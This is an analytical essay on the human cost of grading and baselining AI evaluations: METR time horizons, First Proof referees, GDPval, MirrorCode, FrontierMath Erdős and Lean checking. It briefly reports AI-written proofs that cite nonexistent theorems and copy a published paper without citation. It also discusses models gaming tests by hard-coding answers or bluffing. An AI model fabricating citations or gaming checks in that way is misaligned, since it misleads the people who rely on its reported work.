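With 20 people working full time, 145 attempts of four weeks each would take eight rounds, or more than seven months. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow three- to fourfold in that time. Hiring more people would speed up the work, but Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks that take several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs.

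If METR keeps lengthening its tasks to match the models and pay stays constant, the cost of each attempt also doubles every four months, reaching $8,000 × 2^(m/4) after *m* months.

| Months elapsed | Task length | One attempt | 145 attempts | Full-time work per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 hours | $8,000 | $1.16 million | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 320 hours | $16,000 | $2.32 million | 8 weeks |
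| 8 | 640 hours | $32,000 | $4.64 million | 16 weeks |
| 12 | 1,280 hours | $64,000 | $9.28 million | 32 weeks |

A large AI company could easily pay even the last of these bills, but the time required is a harder problem. By month eight, a single attempt takes about as long as the horizon takes to double. Hiring more people doesn't make an attempt faster, because METR chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. The only way to keep up would be to start timing people on tasks long before any model could do them.

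Lee thought that tasks of up to 160 hours would keep the benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. That follows if time horizons start at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and double every six or seven months. If they double every four months, they would reach 160 hours in about 15 months, or in eight months if frontier models are already at 40 hours.

### Whether METR can simply buy longer tasks

In April 2026, critics of METR's wide intervals argued that METR had the money to fix them easily and should add more long tasks, particularly ones taking between 16 hours and five days. METR staff agreed that the shortage was a problem and said they were working on it. But one METR researcher expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they got longer, and the results to become less valid, until the time horizon in its original form was no longer worth maintaining. The incomplete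 set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years.

The January expansion partly supports the critics. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate in the old suite and 2.3 times in the new one. The cost of what they asked for was also manageable. If each of the 30 tasks in the example took five working days instead of a month, 145 attempts would take 5,800 hours and cost $290,000.

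But such tasks would not have stayed useful for long. By November, if the second-hand figures for Astra are right, the frontier model had a 50 percent success rate on five-day tasks, and METR already needed longer ones. Creating suitable tasks is also slow and can go wrong. MirrorCode, which METR made with Epoch AI, was less representative than hoped and partly saturated before it was finished. AI systems don't yet appear able to take over this work. In one of the November tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of them useful.

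The objection about validity would remain even with unlimited money. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and goals that change along the way. In a note published by METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager or doing it entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no continuing exchange with another person, so its results can't answer this. A suite of month-long tasks that one contractor could do alone would measure a kind of work that few people are given.

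Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the existing tasks are too contrived and that METR relies on a small and biased sample of its peers. The criticism of the sample is partly fair, since METR's own employees did the single-step tasks and most of the outside contractors had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But those contractors were working professionals, and the choice of people affects the length of the measured time horizon more than its growth rate, as long as METR keeps choosing them in the same way. That is hard to do for month-long tasks, because people who can take a month off for a contract at $50 an hour may differ a lot from those who did the eight-hour tasks in a day.

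### Substitutes for measured times

The cheapest substitute for a measured human baseline is an expert's estimate. When nobody has completed an HCAST task under the proper conditions, METR uses the task creator's forecast of how long it will take or the time someone took while testing it. An estimate takes hours instead of months, but it provides no independent check on the expert's judgment.

Errors in estimating how long tasks take people can change the apparent rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with annotators' estimates of how long each would take. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. One likely reason is that annotators underestimated how long contractors would take on the easiest problems, which made early models look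 weaker and later progress look faster.

According to the METR note, a colleague warned that systematic errors in METR's time estimates for long tasks could also distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. If those estimates were twice the true times, the strongest models would appear to have gained one extra doubling, or about four months of progress. Random errors matter much less, because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths.

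METR is also working on having an AI system predict the length of new tasks after calibrating it on tasks that people have already completed. The system could rate thousands of tasks with almost no human work, but its estimates for month-long tasks would be hard to check. In the January suite, calibration above eight hours would have depended on five measured tasks.

Statisticians can infer a task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it, without measuring human times. This ranks the systems but does not express their ability in hours of human work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, combined this approach with METR's human times, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose as human time increased from two minutes to 30, then rose steadily. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them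 than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Because the relationship changes within the range METR has studied, extending it to tasks that take several weeks is risky without some measured human times for tasks of that length.

Observational data come from work people have already done for their own reasons. METR tried using such data from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, while people are cheaper above it.

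The contest gave METR a long record of skilled work that it didn't have to commission, but the record doesn't include the hours people spent. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent speedup, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain, and the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both methods rely on estimates made afterwards. The contributors also said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which don't appear in a list of successful steps. Using these figures, the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. These results come from one unusual project that volunteers had already optimised heavily.

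METR is also exploring other records, including transcripts of programmers working with AI agents. These may show how much time AI saves without producing a time horizon. One METR researcher thought it plausible that in 2027 the group would be able to tell whether AI was making people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon was longer than 200 hours.

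## Grading open-ended work by hand

METR used a program to score its original time-horizon tasks. But no conventional program can decide whether a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is sound, or whether a client would accept a set of architectural drawings, so a qualified person has to examine the work. How long this takes depends on the quality of the work, because a specialist can reject an answer at the first fatal mistake but has to check all of it before accepting it.

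First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives referees' verdicts on 39 AI-written proofs. One proof stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee showed they were false by multiplying every length by *c*, which makes one side grow as *c*⁴ and the other as *c*⁵. Another proof, about a randomly disturbed equation, went wrong in a single citation. It treated a theorem as true everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. According to the report, a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

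Correct proofs can be slow to read too. Three referees accepted an AI-written proof in lattice theory, but one warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, similarly complains in Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

### How First Proof graded 39 proofs

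First Proof began in February 2026 without formal grading. The organisers published ten problems, let anyone try them with any AI system, and discussed the answers online. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said AI had solved around six to eight of the ten.

For the second batch, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved in their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They first tried their problems on several public models, through a service that kept no data, and the organisers dropped two candidates that were too close to known results. Another expert checked each human proof.

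First Proof then ran four AI systems itself, giving each 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses from academic teams, meaning software that calls commercial models many times and has them check and revise the work. ProofCouncil came from a team led from ETH Zurich, Moonshot from UCLA and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

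The problems' authors suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations the organisers had 30, three for each problem. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Each solution carried a random animal name instead of the system's name. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate the editors expected it to be. The referees gave most weight to correctness, and also commented on novelty, writing and citations.

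The referees chose between four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Some were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the editors told them to treat a gap as minor if they felt sure that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were poor. The editorial board read all the reports and settled on one grade for each solution.

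| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

First Proof counts the top two grades as passes. Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) ranks Moonshot ahead of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but each had five passes, and Moonshot cost about 40 times as much to run. Momus may be better than its score, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run.

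The referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hard ones. One solution explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. Another devoted pages to easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant books. In the worst case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

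This kind of writing takes longer to grade than its length suggests. A referee cannot judge the hard step by how carefully the easy ones are written, and has to look up any citation the hard step relies on. Referees also need specialist knowledge to recognise borrowed work. Several solutions to a geometry problem followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line, and two of them never cited it. One of the referees who objected was evidently Schwartz.

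Solutions that were nearly correct took the most thought to grade. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature, but the referees could not find it there. They thought it was probably true, spent a long time considering how to prove it, and debated whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected the solution. Another ProofCouncil solution had the right approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair it.

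Such cases may become more common as systems improve. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that on some of the unsolved problems, the systems had the right overall approach but failed to work out the details. A weaker system would have failed sooner and given the referees less to read.

### Referee-days per solution

Thirty referees working for two days provide 60 referee-days, or about 1.5 for each of the 39 solutions. Two or three referees reviewed each solution, so they wrote between 78 and 117 reports, at half to three-quarters of a day each. These times are upper limits if nobody worked outside the meeting, since some referees may have finished early. They exclude the work of the editors, the people who wrote the problems and the experts who checked the human proofs.

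At eight hours a day, the meeting took up to 480 hours of the referees' time. First Proof gives its referees modest research funding instead of an hourly wage, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, their time would cost up to $24,000, or $615 per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its solutions for about $12 each, so grading one would cost up to about 50 times as much as generating it. Moonshot's solutions cost $480 each to generate, which is much closer to the cost of grading them.

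First Proof repeated the exercise in October with five systems, ten new problems and a limit of 12 pages for the human proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers again met for two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a new scoring scheme with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A wrong answer could now earn a negative score, so a system scored better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a bad proof.

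Siege, a proof-writing tool that Anthropic built for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, declined five of the ten problems. That left 45 solutions to grade, at most 1.3 referee-days for each. At that rate, five more solutions would have taken almost seven more referee-days. Negative marking therefore saves grading time as well as discouraging bluffing, provided the systems can detect their own failures.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results and counts a problem as solved if the answer's average correctness score is at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, an academic harness called MerLean four and Siege three. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. In June, six of ProofCouncil's answers had passed, as had five from OpenAI's earlier model.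 First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI each improved by two problems, which suggests that it now credits ProofCouncil with the answer lost in June.

Computing became much cheaper between the two batches, but the referees' time did not. The cost of OpenAI's entry fell from $117 in June to $36 in October, and ProofCouncil's fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. Both meetings used up to 60 referee-days. At the same $50 an hour, grading a GPT-6 Astra solution cost up to $533, nearly 150 times the $3.60 it cost to generate.

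Every problem in the third batch had a correct solution from at least one system, so the best results have little room to improve on correctness. The systems still differ in their scores for citations and exposition. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. Grading these qualities requires people who know the literature and how a mathematician would write the argument.

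First Proof publishes its problems and solutions after each batch, so the next one needs new problems. The October results replaced the June ones after four months, so the June batch took about 15 referee-days for each month of use. Systems tested after publication can't get the same grading. The developers of the Ansatz system tried the October problems once they were published and had a language model compare the system's results with the published answers, which they acknowledge was not a review of the proofs. The next batch is due in January 2027.

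### Graders from offices and freelance platforms

Commercial work adds another difficulty because two competent people can do the same job well in different ways. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index handle this by comparing the AI system's work with a professional's.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and one by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders judged correctness, and often structure, style and appearance as well. Some graders could probably still guess which work came from a model. For instance, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

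*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, product designs and architectural plans. Graders compare the AI system's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to one overall judgment with a written justification.

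| | First Proof, second batch | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | Research mathematicians in the problem's field | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Question | Is the proof correct? | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Time per judgment | Up to 4 to 6 hours | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
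| Graders per output | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement | No overall rate | 71% | 94.4% |
| Best score | 6 of 10 problems (June 2026) | 47.6% wins or ties (2025) | 2.5% accepted (2025) |

The scores for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index date from their release in autumn 2025. At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best system on GDPval, and the agents tested on the Remote Labor Index nearly always failed. Burnham has since said on Epoch AI's podcast that GDPval is close to saturated but the Remote Labor Index definitely is not.

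GDPval's main results come from 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each and $50 an hour, grading one model would cost $99,000. The cost could be lower if graders ranked several models' work in one sitting. Adamczewski guessed on the podcast that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on the whole benchmark. Grading seven models at this rate would account for about $700,000 of that.

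Grading one AI agent on the Remote Labor Index costs about $6,600, a fifteenth of the GDPval figure. Three graders judge each of the 230 private test projects, and the 690 judgments take 131 hours at 11.4 minutes each. Yet the projects take freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, compared with seven hours for a GDPval task.

Graders can judge a 29-hour project in 11 minutes because the AI systems' attempts have been so poor. Burnham said graders are deciding whether the output is even close to the human one. Once an agent's floor plan looks right, a grader will have to check whether the doors open and the dimensions add up. If each judgment then took an hour, as in GDPval, testing one agent would take 690 hours and cost $34,500, even with the same projects and number of graders.

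### What disagreement adds to the bill

Comparing the Remote Labor Index's 94.4 percent agreement with GDPval's 71 percent is misleading, because graders agree nearly all the time when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree on 95 percent of all projects. The Index's graders were not guessing, since the failures were mostly plain to see. But the 94.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how often they would agree on work of nearly professional quality, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the systems improve.

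GDPval shows what may lie ahead, because its models were already close to the human experts. An agreement rate of 71 percent lets us estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Suppose one of two pieces of work really is better, and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. So a single grader would be wrong about 18 percent of the time.

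A majority vote of three such graders would be right 92 percent of the time, and a vote of five 96 percent. Going from one grader to three removes more than half of the errors but triples the cost. Adding two more removes only about four more errors per hundred judgments. If agreement fell to 60 percent, each grader would be right about 72 percent of the time, and the evaluator would need nine graders to do as well as three do now, which would triple the cost again even if each judgment took no longer.

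This calculation assumes that graders make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. If they all overlook the same flaw, or all prefer attractive formatting, adding more graders won't help. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. Where graders have different tastes, as the *EuroExec* graders may have had, a larger panel measures what share of professionals prefer the work. That share is useful to know, but measuring it well takes far more than three people.

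Mathematicians have an advantage in grading because a proof is either correct or not, and referees can point to the faulty line. Most of the disagreements Abouzaid and colleagues describe were between neighbouring grades. For example, one referee called a proof flawless while another asked for minor revisions, which made no difference to whether it passed. Even so, adding one more referee for every solution would have taken another 20 to 30 referee-days, the upper figure being half as much again as the June meeting.

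OpenAI trained an automated grader to reduce this expense. It agreed with the human graders 66 percent of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them.

### Borrowing judges who already know the work

An evaluator can save some of the experts' reading time by choosing reviewers who have already studied the problem. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the research questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had AI agents investigate them and write papers, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

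An original author already knows where the difficulty lies and which shortcuts fail. The agents also could not have found the answers online. But authors may favour their own approach over a different one that works, which is a reason to add an outside reviewer, as First Proof does. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. For that, evaluators would need a steady supply of researchers willing to hold back finished work and then review a machine's attempt at it.

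Burnham wants evaluators to use existing judges more widely, as Google did at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To grade the students, the Olympiad's judges already start from detailed rubrics, revise them as unexpected solutions come in, and argue over the marks. Burnham and Adamczewski suggest that AI systems could also enter short-story competitions, or that academic reviewers could spend 5 or 10 percent of their reviewing time on AI-written work and be paid well for it by AI companies. Inside companies, a senior insurance adjuster who already signs off junior colleagues' reports could also assess a model's.

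A rubric saves more work when there are more attempts at the same task to grade. Hundreds of students answer the same six Olympiad problems, so the judges can spend days on a rubric and use it hundreds of times. First Proof's referees had at most four solutions to each problem in June, and those often used different approaches. When only one system will attempt a graph theory problem or a consulting report, the grader has no existing rubric to use.

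Borrowed judges also have other duties. Burnham worries about flooding editors with machine-written stories, and some academic fields are already short of referees. He also accepts that evaluators could no longer test a new model on the day it comes out. The Olympiad takes place once a year, and in the four months between First Proof's June and October meetings, OpenAI replaced the model it had entered.

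## Fields where a program can check the answer

First Proof needed referees because the AI systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, doesn't need a referee to confirm its logic. The writer states a theorem using definitions from Lean's library, Mathlib, and then writes the proof in steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't.

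For software, a test suite provides a less rigorous check by running a program on many inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. A program can pass and still fail on an untested input, so passing is weaker evidence than a proof. But with either method, a harder task doesn't take more human time to score. The kernel has more steps to check in the proof of a famous conjecture than in a homework exercise, but a computer does the extra work.

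People still have to set up the check, which can be expensive, but they can reuse it for every model they test. Epoch AI has tried five models on 68 unsolved conjectures, and a Lean-based checker scored all 340 attempts. If every attempt had ended in a prose proof, referees working at First Proof's June rate would have needed more than 500 days to read them, which would have cost about $210,000 at $50 an hour. Many attempts would have produced nothing worth reading, so the actual time and cost would be lower.

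No program can check whether legal advice is good. Whether a contract clause protects a client may depend on how a court reads it years later, and two competent lawyers can disagree about it today. In medicine, even the outcome may not show whether the treatment was good, since patients sometimes recover after bad treatment and die after good treatment. A company can usually try only one strategy and never learns what the alternative would have done. A research paper can be entirely correct and still not be worth writing. In all these fields a specialist has to read the work, so harder tasks cost more to score. Hsu, a researcher at OpenAI, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks that are easy to verify, whereas the tasks people want help with are more loosely specified and harder to judge.

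### MirrorCode

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, AI agents have to rebuild 25 programs, including Unix utilities, cryptography tools and bioinformatics software. An agent can run the original program any number of times and read its documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access.

Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent's copy must produce exactly the same text as the original on every one. About a third of the tests stay hidden, because an agent that could see them all could store the right outputs in a table. Epoch AI scores the copy in a separate environment that does not contain the original program, so the copy can't pass by running it. Epoch AI told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

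Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks, but nobody has timed an engineer doing it. At 40 hours a week and METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, the work would cost between $4,000 and $34,000, or 16 to 135 times as much as the AI run. The AI is much cheaper even at the low end, but the estimate would be far less useful for calculating a time horizon, since the task could take an engineer anywhere from 80 to 680 hours.

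Even the best AI-written copies of gotree failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for handling date annotations. A MirrorCode task counts as solved only if every test passes, so gotree strictly counts as unsolved, and a copy with 200 faults would get the same score. Epoch AI examined the failure and called the copies near-perfect. That is reasonable, but it depends on a human judgment of how much the flaw matters, which the test suite can't provide. The problem is common. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that models that fail a task typically still pass at least 90 percent of its tests.

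The original programs are open-source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. When Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation, it found that models had rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the successes. But a model that can't reproduce a program's code may still have learned how its parts fit together, and working out that structure is a large part of the task. Epoch AI acknowledges that memorisation may have helped, but expects the results to hold for unfamiliar code. Confirming this would require programs whose source code has never been public.

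When Epoch AI released the full benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32 percent. All the models could rebuild the small programs, but none completed a large one. The current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and tests each model on 15 larger ones, three times in each of two programming languages. If each of these 90 runs cost as much as rebuilding gotree, testing one model would cost about $22,600. A single run on one of the largest tasks can cost far more than one on gotree, and one such run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

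### Mathematical problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026 to test models on questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. There is no answer key, so the benchmark is limited to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the example of finding whole numbers that satisfy an equation. A program can check a proposed solution by substituting the numbers into the equation.

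Every problem in Epoch AI's project needs its own checking program, called a verifier. The project's main cost is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and build the verifiers. Epoch AI recovers some of this cost by selling access to the verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Epoch AI tests each verifier on versions of the problem with known solutions, and people and AI models review the code.

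These precautions did not catch every faulty verifier. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Epoch AI removed two of the benchmark's 50 problems in July because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". A model could have made a discovery on either problem and received no credit.

Verifiers can also accept answers that don't solve the problem. Some accept strong numerical evidence, such as factoring certain very large numbers within a time limit. That would suggest, but not prove, that the model had found a new general method, so a mathematician has to confirm a solution before Epoch AI adds it to the headline count. HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, has a similar weakness. Some of its tasks ask for a formula that matches a known number to many decimal places, and a model could cheat by typing in the digits. HorizonMath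 uses an AI judge to reject such answers, so its scoring is no longer fully mechanical.

A model's failure on these problems is also hard to interpret. A verifier can check an object a model finds, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, and nobody knows which ones.

Lean avoids this difficulty because a model can use it to prove that a conjecture is false. For a separate benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems in his online catalogue of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. He picked those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

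A program called Comparator then checks the submission in isolation. It confirms that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, has added no assumptions, and has not redefined a term to make the conjecture trivially true. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra could spend more than Epoch AI intended, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the software assumed a rate about half the real one. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because its $405 cost exceeded the limit.

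Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
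| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Finding every tree of a given size in a network with enough links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the table leave out failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing bill for all the attempts at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate roughly $10,000 per solution for the official run, based on a $300 limit and a 3 percent success rate.

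By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had known solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a single release by OpenAI. A quarter of the benchmark was solved in about two months. Later models may see those solutions in training, so Epoch AI would have to drop the 17 and use the remaining 51 to compare models fairly. Even when a program can score the answers, questions become less useful once their solutions are published, and replacing them would require more of Bloom's time.

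### Stating the problem and translating the proof

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. AI tools wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When the benchmark came out, Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and said it was looking for more specialists to check the statements.

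The original question may itself be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One of them used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Bloom had a different problem with the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be five, six or seven, but a question that asks for a number can't be proved or disproved, so he replaced it with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

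Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it in prose. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The prose proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from one deep theorem that the prose proof could cite but that Mathlib did not contain. A model that found such an argument could easily use up its $300 budget before finishing the translation, so scores on FrontierMath Erdős may substantially understate mathematical ability. Epoch AI avoided Lean in Open Problems partly for this reason.

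AI systems can now do much of the translation themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

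But machine translation gives human experts a new job, which is to check that the formal and prose versions agree. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, verifying the Lean proof does not show that the proof in the paper is correct.

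OpenAI's next claim to part of a million-dollar prize problem raised doubts about the statement being proved. On 26 October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page manuscript private, then released the Lean code and later the manuscript. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, by Peter Woit of Columbia University, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem says is not enough without further results. Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, but this objection rests on the published wording of the problem. Checking the proof with the kernel could not have revealed such a gap, because a proof of a weaker theorem is still valid.

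The committee's outside assessments didn't settle the question of importance either. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they mainly check whether the Lean statements match the prose claims. That check is necessary, but few people have the expertise in both physics and formal proof that it requires.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro,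 OpenAI's premium service.

In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs of all ten results. Quartz (2026) noted that these proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. In the October release, about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

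OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi (*New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae (*Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

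The kernel catches sign errors that break an argument, so unsurprisingly the withdrawn manuscripts were unformalised. But three related papers can't establish an error rate for the rest, and which errors surface first depends on which papers people read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the unformalised majority.

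If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results lack a Lean proof. Checking them by hand would take about 330 referee-days at First Proof's June rate. This is probably an underestimate, because First Proof chose problems with short human proofs. The estimate also assumes that the right specialists are available in every field.

Outside checking was piecemeal up to late November. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group did not endorse the results. Individual mathematicians looked at papers close to their own interests. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, went through 30 manuscripts related to his work in number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts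 first, which would at least have let readers start with results whose logic was secure.

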